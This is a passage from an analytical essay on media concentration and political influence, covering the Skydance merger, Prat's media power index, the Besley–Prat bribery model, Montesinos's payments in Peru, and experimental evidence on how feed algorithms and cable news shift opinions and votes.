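Twelve states, led by California, tried to stop the Skydance merger but settled on 21 September. According to CBS News' *Paramount Skydance reaches antitrust deal with states over Warner Bros. Discovery purchase* (2026), California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the settlement was "not a vote of support for this merger". Skydance agreed to set up a News Editorial Independence Board within 180 days. Its five members, all journalists with at least ten years' experience, will write editorial principles for CBS and CNN and settle disputes between the newsrooms and management. But Skydance's board of directors, which Ellison chairs, will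 appoint the members and receive their reports. Colorado and Washington joined the rest of the settlement but refused to sign the terms on the editorial board. According to Grantham-Philips, Connecticut's attorney general had wanted the company to part with both news operations.

### From market share to attention share

Competition authorities usually measure concentration one market at a time, often by squaring each company's percentage share and adding up the results. A monopoly scores 10,000, and ten equal companies score 1,000. *Media Power* (Prat, 2015) cites scores of 545 for American radio, 253 for television stations and 191 for daily newspapers. At the time, the Justice Department called any industry below 1,500 unconcentrated. Yet Ben Bagdikian's standard book on the subject described American media as the domain of five companies.

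Market shares are a misleading measure of influence because they don't show how much each person relies on a given source. One person may watch CNN, read the Post and scroll through Facebook, while her neighbour gets all his news from CNN. CNN has far more influence over the neighbour, but its ratings count both viewers equally.

In 2003 the US Federal Communications Commission tried to combine television, radio, newspapers and the internet in a single index. It gave equal weight to every outlet of the same kind in the same city, so in New York the New York Times counted the same as the Staten Island Advance. A court threw out the index, as Prat's essay *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age* (Knight First Amendment Institute) recounts.

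Prat proposed starting from the voter instead. If a voter uses four news sources, each gets a quarter of her attention. A source's attention share is the average of these fractions over all voters, counting zero for voters who never use it. Where surveys record how long people spend with each source, researchers can divide attention by minutes rather than equally.

Kennedy and Prat give an example with three groups of voters, each a third of the electorate. The first group watches only the channel TV1. The second watches TV2 and reads the newspaper NP1, and the third reads the newspaper NP2 and two news websites. Each source reaches a third of the voters and has half of its market, so all six are equal by the usual measures. But TV1 has all of the first group's attention, which gives it an attention share of 1/3. TV2 has only half of the second group's attention, because that group also reads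 NP1, so its share is 1/6.

### The power index

Prat then asks how lopsided an election a source could overturn. Suppose that candidate B would win a share *s* of the vote if everybody reported fairly. An owner with attention share *a* throws everything behind candidate A, and in the worst case a fraction *a* of the voters follows. B is left with (1 − *a*)*s*. The owner can just force a tie when

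(1 − *a*)*s* = 1/2, or *s* = 1/(2(1 − *a*)).

In a fair election B would have led A by *s* − (1 − *s*), which is 2*s* − 1. Putting in the value of *s* gives the media power index:

power = *a*/(1 − *a*).

For TV1, *a* is 1/3, so its power is (1/3)/(2/3), or 1/2. It could turn a 75–25 defeat for its candidate into a tie. An owner with half of all attention has a power of 1 and could get its candidate elected in any race.

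| Source | Attention share | Power | Result it could turn into a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 75–25 |
| TV2 or NP1, separately owned | 1/6 | 1/5 | 60–40 |
| NP2 or either website | 1/9 | 1/8 | about 56–44 |
| TV2 and NP1 under one owner | 1/3 | 1/2 | 75–25 |

In the last row, one person buys both TV2 and NP1. Shares of the television and newspaper markets stay the same, but the second group of voters now hears from only one owner. The combined power of 1/2 is greater than the sum of the two separate powers, because the index rises faster than the attention share.

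These are upper limits, because Prat assumes that the owner cares only about the election, that voters neither notice the slant nor switch channels, and that rivals do not respond. Kennedy and Prat applied the index to a 2017 survey of more than 72,000 people in 36 countries. The leading news organisation had an attention share of about 12 per cent in the average country, and the highest share was the BBC's, at 34 per cent. By the formula, the BBC could overturn a 76–24 election, which nobody seriously expects. If only a tenth of voters behaved as Prat assumes, its effective share would be 3.4 per cent and it could overturn a margin of about 3.5 percentage points. Measured effects are much smaller than the worst case, so the index is better for ranking owners than for predicting votes.

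In the American ranking for 2017, News Corp (Prat's label for the Murdoch outlets) was first, Facebook second and CNN third, and CBS was also in the top ten. If one owner has both CNN and CBS, their shares add together.

A British case shows that regulators can use such figures. In 2017 Rupert Murdoch's 21st Century Fox wanted to buy all of Sky, a broadcaster with a large news operation. The European Commission cleared the deal because it saw no threat to competition. British regulators then looked at shares of attention. Sky had about 6 per cent and Murdoch's newspapers about 3 per cent, so the combined group would have been the third largest, behind the BBC and ITN. The regulators recommended allowing the purchase only if Fox gave up Sky News, and Fox never completed it. The American states fought Skydance under antitrust law, which is mainly about prices and competition. They obtained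 an advisory structure for the newsrooms but did not obtain the sale of either newsroom.

### What it costs a government to buy silence

*Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* (Besley and Prat, 2006) models the other danger, a government that pays news outlets to suppress a story.

Voters cannot tell before they vote whether the politician in office is good or bad. If she is bad, journalists may obtain proof, and in the simplest version of the model, all the outlets obtain it together. They cannot invent stories, so she can manipulate the news only by bribing them to withhold it. The bribe may be cash or a favour such as a tariff, a licence or a merger approval.

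Publishing proof of a scandal brings in audience and advertising worth a total of *v*. An outlet that publishes alone earns all of it, and if five publish, each earns a fifth. One report is enough to inform every voter, so paying outlets to stay silent helps the politician only if she pays all of them.

Suppose that nine of ten outlets have agreed to keep quiet. The tenth can break the story alone and earn all of *v*, so it will refuse any offer worth less. The same is true of every outlet, so the politician must pay each one at least *v*, even though each would have earned only a tenth of *v* if all had published.

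Favours also cost something to deliver. Let τ be the politician's cost of giving an outlet a benefit worth one dollar. Prosecutors and disclosure rules raise τ. Silencing *n* outlets then costs *n* × τ × *v*, and if staying in office is worth *r* to her, she will pay as long as

*n* ≤ *r*/(τ*v*).

In an invented example, the story is worth $1 million to an outlet that publishes it alone, each dollar of benefit to an outlet costs the politician two dollars, and staying in office is worth $12 million to her.

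| | Two outlets | Ten outlets |
|---|---|---|
| What each would earn if all published | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| What each would earn by publishing alone | $1 million | $1 million |
| Cost of silencing one outlet | $2 million | $2 million |
| Cost of silencing all of them | $4 million | $20 million |
| Outcome | She pays, and voters learn nothing | She cannot afford it, and the story comes out |

In this example, the press is safe once it has more than six outlets. If each outlet accepted only what it would have earned with every outlet publishing, the total bill would be $2 million in both columns, and having more outlets would give no protection.

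The ten outlets in the model are independent of one another. If two people owned all ten instead, the politician would need only two deals, and the price would fall from $20 million back to $4 million. Putting CBS and CNN under one owner likewise removes a company that might have published what the other held back.

Having many outlets does not protect the press if a politician gives up little by granting their owners favours. Besley and Prat point out that until 2003 the FIAT group, a carmaker, controlled two of Italy's top three national newspapers. Limits on Asian car imports, subsidies for new cars and road building all benefited FIAT. A minister who already wants such policies gives up almost nothing by granting them. If a dollar of benefit cost the politician in the example only 50 cents, she could silence all ten outlets for $5 million. In this way, a country can have dozens of titles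 and still have a captured press, as Hungary did.

Besley and Prat may be too hopeful in expecting companies with many small shareholders to be the hardest to influence. Disney has no controlling family, but in December 2024 its subsidiary ABC News agreed to pay $15 million to settle a defamation suit from Donald Trump. However its shares are divided, Disney's theme parks and films give it a lot to lose from a quarrel with a president.

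Data from 88 countries fit the model loosely. Where the five largest newspapers had more than 75 per cent of the market, heads of government had been in office for 10.8 years on average, compared with 5.3 years elsewhere. Corruption was also higher, at 3.5 compared with 2.4 on a scale from 0 to 6. Besley and Prat call this evidence crude and do not claim that concentration caused either difference. Causation could also run the other way, since a ruler who has been in power for decades has had time to concentrate the press.

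### The price list in Peru

Peru offers a much closer test because the man who paid the bribes kept records. Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran the intelligence service under President Alberto Fujimori in the 1990s, made people sign contracts for their bribes and secretly filmed many of the meetings. McMillan and Zoido (2004), in *How to Subvert Democracy*, used these records to compare the bribes he paid between 1998 and 2000.

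| Who took the money | Usual monthly bribe | Monthly total |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 | Under $300,000 |
| Senior judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | About $250,000 for all judges, a guess from incomplete records |
| The three largest private television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million | More than $3 million for all channels |

The largest channel received about five times as much as all the opposition politicians combined. In exchange for $500,000 a month, Channel 2 let Montesinos review each day's news before broadcast and promised to show nothing about politics without his written approval.

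McMillan and Zoido explain the gap much as Besley and Prat would. Fujimori's party had 51 of the 120 seats in Congress, so Montesinos needed ten more for a majority. He bribed twelve opposition members to change parties and five others to stay in theirs and inform for him. With 69 opposition members to choose from, he could refuse anyone who asked too much. He needed three of the five Supreme Court judges, but he needed every widely watched channel because any one of them could expose him, so each owner could demand a high price.

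Part of the answer must simply be that television owners were rich and a few thousand dollars would not have interested them. However, the channels were heavily in debt, which should have made their owners cheaper to bribe. McMillan and Zoido add that television, unlike a judge, can tell millions of people about an abuse and let each of them know that the others have seen it too, which makes people readier to protest.

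Baruch Ivcher, the majority owner of Channel 2, said that he had turned down an offer of $19 million. After the channel reported on torture by intelligence agents, the government stripped him of his Peruvian citizenship. Foreigners could not own television channels, so a judge friendly to the government gave control to the minority shareholders, who made the deal with Montesinos. In Besley and Prat's model, a politician can only pay media owners, but a real one can also threaten them. Fujimori's treatment of Ivcher had political consequences, including demonstrations in Lima and a resolution of protest in the US House of Representatives.

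Montesinos left one cable channel, Channel N, unbribed. Only tens of thousands of people watched it, and its owner, the old and solvent newspaper El Comercio, might have refused a bribe anyway. On 14 September 2000 an opposition congressman, Fernando Olivera, showed journalists a stolen videotape of Montesinos paying another congressman to change sides. Channel N broadcast it repeatedly. Montesinos ordered the other channels to play the story down, but they began to broadcast the tape too. Fujimori later fled to Japan, where he resigned by fax.

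The ending fits the model well, since one outlet that Montesinos hadn't bribed was enough to undo the silence he was buying for about $3 million a month. The earlier years fit less well, because El Comercio and La República had criticised the government all along and Fujimori still won a third term in May 2000, in an election that many people thought he had rigged. A single honest report informs everyone in the model, but in Peru the report had to be a film of the crime, and the big channels had to rebroadcast it. The bribes also show how much Montesinos thought television was worth to him, but they don't measure how much it changed votes.

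### What an owner can do without giving an order

Montesinos met the channels' owners every day at 12:30 to plan the evening news. Owners in freer countries rarely need such crude methods to shape coverage.

Owners can choose the editor. Ellison has kept Mark Thompson, a former head of the BBC, in charge of CNN, and Bari Weiss remains at CBS News, where Skydance's ownership has brought considerable editorial turmoil. Anyone in such a post knows that the owner can remove them. Owners can also set the budget. Skydance must cut $6 billion in costs over three years, and Megan Duncan, a journalism professor at Virginia Tech, told Grantham-Philips that CNN and CBS might share the findings of one big interview. Viewers would then get fewer independent accounts of the same event, even if nobody suppressed anything.

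Controlling which stories run works best when the public does not notice what was left out. When none of the bought channels covered a Peruvian opposition candidate's press conference, Montesinos remarked that it "never existed."

On a platform, the equivalent is ranking. Press Gazette (2026) reports that news use on Facebook, still the biggest social network for news, began growing again after a 2025 algorithm change made publishers' posts more prominent. Meta could reverse the change just as easily, and a user who then saw less news could not tell whether the company had changed the ranking or her friends were sharing less of it. Owners who also have AI companies can similarly adjust a chatbot's answers.

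The last lever is really the government's, and it works through the owner's other businesses. Reich's example is Paramount's $16 million settlement with Trump over the editing of *60 Minutes*. Reuters Institute's *United States* (2026) recounts that the comedian Stephen Colbert called the payment a "big fat bribe" on his CBS show, and that CBS announced the show's cancellation in mid-2025. CBS said its reasons were financial, and nobody outside the company can prove otherwise. Deference is typically hard to prove because the owner nearly always has a respectable reason for doing what an official would like.

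Officials expect ownership to matter. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, complained about CNN's coverage of the war with Iran and said "the sooner David Ellison takes over that network, the better". In September 2026 Trump barred CNN, Politico and MS NOW from the White House, and all three sued. CNN dropping its case while the others continued would be a better sign of capture than any remark by Ellison or Hegseth.

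### The owners' defence and the scattered audience

Ellison says editorial decisions at the two networks are a matter for Thompson and Weiss, according to Knapp (2026), in *David Ellison Insists Corporate Will Stay Out of Editorial Decisions*. He also says the company has not talked to any political leader about news, beyond saying it wants to be in the business of truth and trust. Thompson told his staff he had "real confidence" in the new owners. Charles Schreger, who teaches at New York University's business school, doubts that Skydance would have kept Thompson if it meant to direct him. Saudi, Qatari and Emirati state funds will hold large indirect stakes in Skydance, but without votes.

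In *CNN and CBS News Will Stay Separate Under Skydance*, written a week after the merger, Katz (2026) expects events to test how separate the two newsrooms can remain. J. Christopher Hamilton of Syracuse University has said the test would be whether their independence survives once it becomes costly for the parent company.

Some research supports the owners. Prat cites a study by Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, who found that who owned an American newspaper had no significant effect on its slant. A paper that annoys its readers loses them, and most owners want to keep them. But Ruben Durante and Brian Knight found sudden changes in Italian state television when Silvio Berlusconi came to power. The studies suggest that owners follow the market when news is their business but may not when they have other things to gain, as most of the owners in the table above do.

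Most of the fall in trust in CBS News probably has nothing to do with Ellison, so it is weak evidence that viewers punish interference. The share of Americans who trust the network fell from 48 to 38 per cent in a year, according to Barrett Media's *NBC News, ABC News Most Trusted U.S. TV News Brands* (2026), but Fox News also lost ten points and MS NOW lost nine.

A better objection to premise 1 is that the audience has scattered, and anybody with a phone can now reach a number of people that once required a broadcasting licence. The share of Americans who get news from television fell from 72 per cent in 2013 to 45 per cent in 2026, so CBS and CNN together may well have less influence on the public than a single network had in the 1970s. In 2025 social media and video networks overtook television as a source of news in the United States, and BBC's *Social media now main source of news in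 US, research suggests* reports that almost a quarter of Americans saw content from the podcaster Joe Rogan in a single week. Reuters Institute (2026) finds the same shift across 48 countries taken together.

However, much of that audience has moved from a few broadcasters to a few platforms. A thousand independent commentators on YouTube still depend on one company's ranking. This makes attention share hard to assign, because it is unclear whether a New York Times article read on Facebook should count towards the newspaper's share or Meta's. Prat himself advises great caution with Facebook's figures, since the user, her friends and a secret algorithm all affect what she sees.

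Averages also obscure the fact that some people still rely on very few news sources. Kennedy and Prat found that a high-income man with a graduate degree typically follows about twice as many sources as a low-income woman who did not go to college. An owner who reaches people with only one or two sources has more power than the total number of channels suggests.

The number of new voices that can do their own reporting also matters. In an extension of their model, Besley and Prat let outlets decide how much to spend on reporting. A few spend heavily, many spend little, and the politician pays off only those that have discovered something. In this version, a podcaster without reporters adds nothing to what the politician has to pay. But an outlet can also matter by airing what someone else has found. A politician obtained the tape that brought down Fujimori, and Channel N only had to be willing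 to show it.

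## How far can an owner change opinions and votes?

Montesinos clearly thought that television could sway the Peruvian public, and premise 3 of the case against concentrated owners is true only if he was right. This is hard to test because people choose their own news. Fox News viewers vote Republican more often than other Americans, but many watch Fox because they already favor Republicans and would vote that way without it. Researchers can separate influence from choice only when people receive a channel or a feed for reasons unrelated to their politics, either because a researcher assigns it at random or because some accident has much the same effect.

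### Switching X's algorithm on

In 2023 users of X could choose between two feeds. One showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. In the other, the default, an algorithm reordered those posts, hid some and added posts from accounts they didn't follow. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks that summer. Participants all used X at least several times a month, and 4,965 of them completed the final survey.

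Before the experiment, 76 per cent of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24 per cent used the chronological one, so Gauthier and colleagues could test the effect of switching in either direction. They compared people who switched feeds with people who did not, separately for the 1,206 who started on the chronological feed and the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic one.

| Outcome, in standard deviations | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
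|---|---|---|
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and dislike of the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread. If views follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.12 standard deviations moves the middle person out of 100 to about where the 55th used to be. People who switched the algorithm on were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were also 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively.

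These changes are modest, though seven weeks is a short time. The estimates are also imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for policy priorities runs from 0.02 to 0.20, so the true effect could be negligible or nearly twice the estimate. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the movement, while Democrats hardly changed, although the sample is too small to be sure. The algorithm changed people's opinions about current news but did not measurably shift their party loyalties toward the Republicans.

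### Why switching it off did not undo the effect

Gauthier and colleagues think that if the algorithm moves people to the right, the accounts those people have started to follow keep them from drifting back when they stop using it.

Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first hundred posts in each of their feeds. The algorithmic feed contained more posts from political activists than the chronological feed, and it favoured conservative posts far more than liberal ones. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow some of the people it showed them. By the end, 11.7 per cent of them followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. Users continue to see posts from the accounts they have followed after they turn the algorithm off. Gauthier and colleagues found that a chronological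 feed would show 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts to people who had switched the algorithm on than to those who had not.

Differences between the users might also explain the asymmetry. Those on the chronological feed had deliberately left the default, and they were older, better educated and more interested in hard news than the rest. The asymmetry remained after Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the data to remove these differences, but they cannot rule out a difference in personality. People who insist on controlling their feed may also react differently when they lose that control.

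An experiment from the 2024 US elections also supports the explanation that followed accounts change people's views. In *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), researchers used quizzes with incentives to get young American adults to follow progressive or non-political video creators. This time the shift was to the left on policy, among those who followed the progressive creators. If follows matter this much, a law that lets users turn the algorithm off will do little for people who already follow the accounts it suggested.

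### Why the Facebook and Instagram experiments found almost nothing

The X result surprised many researchers because larger experiments had found no such effect. Meta worked with outside academics on a series of studies during the 2020 US election. In one of them, *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a random group of users to chronological feeds for three months. These users' political attitudes did not measurably change, even though they spent much less time on the platforms and saw very different content. According to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), the share of content from untrustworthy sources on Facebook rose by more than two-thirds and the share of uncivil content fell by almost half.

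Other changes to the feed had equally little effect. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* found no effect on eight measures of attitude when researchers cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* found no detectable effect from removing political ads for six weeks.

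The most drastic of these experiments paid people to stay off the platforms. For *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered $150 to a random 27 per cent of them to stay away for the six weeks before the election, and $25 to the others to stay away for one week. The longer break had effects close to zero on polarisation, turnout and belief in the election's legitimacy.

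It was less clear whether leaving Facebook affected votes for Trump. People who left were slightly less likely to report voting for him, a difference of 1.16 percentage points in his share of the combined vote for him and Joe Biden in this sample. Matthew Gentzkow told Nieman Lab that this would happen if 1 per cent of voters switched from Trump to Biden. After an adjustment for the number of outcomes tested, the result just missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance, so it is only weak evidence of an effect.

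The Meta and X findings conflict less than they seem to. Guess and colleagues took the algorithm away from people who were used to it, and neither those people nor X users who made the same switch changed their views. The Meta project had no group comparable to the 1,206 X users who went from a chronological feed to the algorithm.

The two sets of studies also measured different things. Allcott and colleagues' index of issue polarisation measures how closely people's opinions match those of their own party. If everyone moved one step to the right, Republicans would score higher and Democrats lower, and the average might not change. This difference in measurement cannot be the whole explanation, because the deactivation study also measured how favourably people viewed Trump, and that did not change.

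The platforms also differ in how much political content they show. Roughly half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected from X were political. On Facebook, links to political news made up 3.9 per cent of what American adults saw in the months around the 2020 election. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but the gap is large. The timing may also matter. The X study took place during a politically quiet summer, whereas in the last weeks of a presidential campaign voters hear about politics from many sources, so a change to one feed is a small part of the total.

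Meta changed Facebook's news feed in early November 2020, in the middle of the experiments, and users then saw relatively more news from trustworthy outlets until the following March. This also complicates the comparison, because the people who kept the algorithm were using a version that favored trustworthy outlets more than usual. Iyer recounts that Michael Wagner, the academic who evaluated the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but thought Meta had influenced the agenda enough to make the researchers less independent.

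All of these experiments change one person's feed at a time, while her friends, her newspaper and the politicians she votes for stay the same. If an owner changed everyone's feed at once, her friends, newspaper and politicians would change too and might influence her in turn. Allcott and colleagues warn that removing Facebook from a whole country could have effects that their study could not detect.

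### Fox News and the accidents of cable television

Television studies can capture some of these wider effects, because a new channel reaches a whole town. Rupert Murdoch launched Fox News in October 1996, and by November 2000 about a fifth of American towns with cable could get it. Cable companies had few free slots and signed their contracts at different times, so neighbouring towns received the channel in different years. Conservatives could choose to watch Fox where it was available, but they didn't control whether their local cable company carried it.

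DellaVigna and Kaplan, in *The Fox News Effect*, compared voting in 9,256 towns. Between the presidential elections of 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns where cable carried Fox News than in similar towns where it did not. They found no such gap in the elections of 1988, 1992 and 1996. A gap before the channel existed would have suggested that cable companies favoured towns already moving to the right.

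Most people in those towns did not watch Fox, so its effect on the people who did must have been larger. The persuasion rate *f* is the share of viewers who were not already going to vote Republican but did so because of the channel:

*f* = (extra Republican vote share ÷ extra audience) × (turnout² ÷ Democratic voters as a share of adults).

The second bracket adjusts for the fact that Fox could win over non-voters as well as Democrats. With turnout of 56 per cent and Democratic voters at 30.6 per cent of adults, it comes to about 1.02. In one version of the calculation, Fox's arrival raised the Republican vote share by 0.42 percentage points and the share of residents who watched the channel by 12.7 percentage points, so *f* is 0.0042 ÷ 0.127 × 1.02, or about 3.4 per cent. When DellaVigna and Kaplan compared only towns in the same county, *f* was 8.3 per cent.

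These figures count anyone who remembered watching Fox in the past week as a viewer. If we count only people who watched for at least half an hour, the same change in votes comes from far fewer viewers, and the persuasion rate rises to between 12 and 28 per cent. We therefore know the effect on towns much better than the effect on individual viewers.

Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, later found that nearly 40 per cent of the towns DellaVigna and Kaplan had counted as lacking Fox could get it. With better data, the original method gives an effect of 0.26 to 0.36 points. By 2008 almost every cable system carried Fox, so Martin and Yurukoglu needed a different source of chance variation, and they used its channel number. People watch a channel more if it is number 25 than if it is number 65, and cable companies often numbered new channels in order of arrival.

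A typical difference in channel position led people to watch Fox for about 2.5 more minutes a week. Among the viewers affected, the Republican share of the vote rose by 0.3 points. Local taste does not seem to explain this, because satellite subscribers, who all had the same national line-up, did not watch more Fox in places where the local cable company had given it a low number. The estimated effect for MSNBC, a liberal channel, was close to zero but very imprecise.

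A newspaper's slant does not always influence readers as intended. In 2005, Alan Gerber, Dean Karlan and Daniel Bergan gave households in the Washington area free subscriptions to either the liberal Washington Post or the conservative Washington Times. The Post made people more likely to say they had voted Democratic, and the Times, if it had any effect, did the same.

### From percentage points to election results

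Fox News reached only about a third of households in 2000, and DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that it added 0.15 to 0.2 points to the Republican vote share nationwide, or about 200,000 votes. George W. Bush won Florida, and therefore the presidency, by 537 votes that year. He and Al Gore together received about 5.8 million votes there, and 0.15 per cent of that is roughly 8,700. If Fox News had its average effect in Florida, it probably decided who became president. The same effect would not have changed the result in a state that one candidate won by 55 to 45.

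Martin and Yurukoglu built a model of viewers and voters to estimate what would have happened in three elections without Fox News on cable. They found that Fox's influence grew quickly because more people watched and its coverage moved further to the right.

| Election | Republican share of the two-party vote | Estimated effect of Fox | Share without Fox | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 49.7% | 0.46 points | 49.3% | Bush probably loses Florida and the presidency |
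| 2004 | 51.2% | 3.59 points | 47.7% | John Kerry wins the popular vote |
| 2008 | 46.3% | 6.34 points | 40.0% | Barack Obama wins by more |

An owner's power over an election depends as much on how close the election is as on how many people he can persuade. The smallest effect in the table may have changed who became president, even though the largest did not change who governed.

The two later estimates call for caution because they rest on a model in which Fox disappears, nothing replaces it, and the Democrats do not adjust their campaign. Benton Institute's *A New study shows that Fox News is more powerful* quotes Ali Yurukoglu as saying that the uncertainty is considerable and the effect was higher than he would have guessed. But even if the true effect in 2004 were only half as large, Bush would still have lost the popular vote without Fox, taking 49.4 per cent. Yurukoglu also told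 the American Economic Association that removing MSNBC could flip a close election too, since anything could.

Prat's worst case is much larger than the effects researchers have measured. By his formula, an owner with a third of all attention could win an election for a candidate who would otherwise lose 75–25. Even an effect as large as the 2008 estimate would reverse only a loss of about 56–44.

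The X experiment's results cannot be converted into votes, because it measured opinions and found no change in partisanship. About 21 per cent of American adults say they use X. If all of them reacted to the algorithm as the 1,206 participants did, the adult population would become about one percentage point more likely to prioritise Republican issues. This is a rough upper limit, and the real figure is probably lower because many users open X only occasionally.

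### How much of this did the owners intend?

An algorithm can favour one side without anyone deciding that it should. The algorithm on X already favoured one side before Elon Musk took over in October 2022. When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept a random group of users on the chronological one. Ferenc Huszár and colleagues, most of whom worked for the company, compared the two groups in 2020 and found that the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of seven countries.

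So the platform was already tilted when Musk bought it. He may have made the tilt stronger, but Gauthier and colleagues have no measurements of their own from before the sale to compare against. They also ran their experiment about a year before Musk endorsed Trump in July 2024, so it is weak evidence of how X ranks posts today.

Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist in Rome, thinks the tilt is a by-product of ranking for engagement. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), he says the algorithm promotes whatever holds attention, which in the United States in 2023 happened to be conservative content. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average. In another country the same system might favour the left. On this account the owner is less of a propagandist, but he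 is still responsible for a tilt he knows about and leaves in place.

Other experiments suggest what an owner could achieve by deliberately changing the feed. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to move hostile and antidemocratic posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 X users. Within ten days, this changed how people felt about the opposing party. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit, four of them designed to reduce polarisation. The researchers wanted to reduce hostility, but an owner has better access to the feed and could use the same method to increase it.

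Television provides firmer evidence of intention. Martin and Yurukoglu calculate that Fox would have attracted the most viewers with a much more centrist slant than the one it chose. Murdoch may have given up viewers for influence, although a smaller, more loyal audience can also be profitable.

Sinclair Broadcast Group's purchases of local television stations in the United States come closest to isolating an owner's effect. In *Local News and National Politics* (2019), Gregory Martin and Joshua McCrain compared stations that Sinclair bought in 2017 with other stations in the same cities. Because stations in a city serve the same public, a change in local taste could not explain a change only at the station Sinclair bought. After the purchase, Sinclair's new stations replaced some of their local political coverage with national politics, and their slant moved to the right. They also lost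 a few viewers, which suggests that Sinclair was not simply giving the public what it wanted. The study measured news coverage and audiences, not votes.

Silvio Berlusconi gained votes in Italy from television programmes that had almost no political content. His commercial network, Mediaset, spread across the country in the early 1980s and reached some towns several years before others. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) compared towns with early and late access, using differences in signal reception so that a town's politics did not determine which group it fell into. Early access raised the vote for Berlusconi's party by about one percentage point in 1994, when he first ran for office, and the effect lasted through five elections.

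In those early years Mediaset showed entertainment and hardly any news, and Berlusconi did not yet have a party. Durante and his co-authors found that people who had watched the channels as children were less civic-minded as adults, and argue that this made them more open to his populist appeals. If so, a study of bias in the news would have missed the effect.

### What people never hear about

Surveys of attitudes are good at detecting whether people have changed their minds about a question, but an owner can also influence which questions they think about, which political scientists call agenda-setting. The 4.7-point shift on X is an example, since it concerns which issues people ranked as most important. A voter whose opinion of immigration stays the same may still vote differently if she comes to think it matters more than health care.

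X's algorithm also showed posts from news organisations 58 per cent less often than the chronological feed did, and activists and entertainers took much of the space. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, told Science Media Centre Spain that X matters more than its share of users suggests, because journalists and politicians carry its topics into newspapers and parliamentary debates. People who have never opened the app may then argue about topics it promoted, but an experiment on its users would count them as unaffected.

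Losing a source of news can make people less informed without changing their politics. In the deactivation experiment, people who left Facebook became worse at telling real news events from invented ones, by about 0.1 standard deviations. For example, they were less likely to know that undercover agents had foiled a plot to kidnap the governor of Michigan. They also seemed slightly less likely to believe false stories, though that result was not statistically significant. Allcott and colleagues combined both kinds of knowledge in one index, where the gains partly offset the losses and the overall effect looked negligible.

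The effect of keeping a story out of every outlet is even harder to measure. Experiments compare people who were exposed to some coverage with people who weren't. If one owner, or several under pressure from the same minister, keeps a bribery scandal out of every outlet, neither group hears of it and the measured effect is zero. Surveys don't help either, because people can't have an opinion about a scandal they've never heard of. The small effects in this literature come mostly from countries where people who lose one source can turn to many others, so we can't infer from them what happens when every source omits the same story.

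Russia in 1999 came closer to that situation. NTV was the only national television channel independent of the government, and about a quarter of the population could not receive it. *Media and Political Persuasion* (2011) compared voting in that year's parliamentary election in places with and without NTV's signal. The study adjusted for differences such as a town's size and wealth, after which reception depended largely on transmitters that had nothing to do with local politics. It also followed individual voters, and found that those who watched NTV were more likely to vote for the opposition than non-viewers who had stated the same voting intentions a month earlier.

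NTV reduced the government party's vote share by 8.9 percentage points, raised the main opposition parties' share by 6.3 points, and lowered turnout by 3.8 points. The effect on the government party is more than ten times DellaVigna and Kaplan's largest estimate for Fox in 2000. Russian voters had weak ties to parties, which were often only months old. In areas without NTV, national television news came from channels on the government's side, whereas Fox viewers could also watch CNN and three broadcast networks.

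But the estimate reflects the slant of NTV's owner as well as the facts that the state channels left out. The owner, Vladimir Gusinsky, was a media tycoon who opposed the government party and had political interests of his own. The state-controlled gas company Gazprom took over the channel in 2001.

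## Can control of information cause mass deaths?

Control of information can cause mass deaths only indirectly, and some uses of it, such as shifting an election by a few percentage points, may not lead to any. Broadcasters can incite their audience to kill, and censors can suppress warnings that would have saved lives. A badly informed society may also cope worse with another danger, such as a pandemic or a nuclear crisis. The evidence is strongest for incitement, but suppressed warnings have probably killed more people.

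### Radio and the killing in Rwanda

Between April and July 1994, soldiers, militias and civilians from Rwanda's Hutu majority killed between 500,000 and a million people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. The country's most popular radio station, Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), called Tutsis cockroaches and urged Hutus to exterminate them. An international court later found its founders guilty of instigating genocide.

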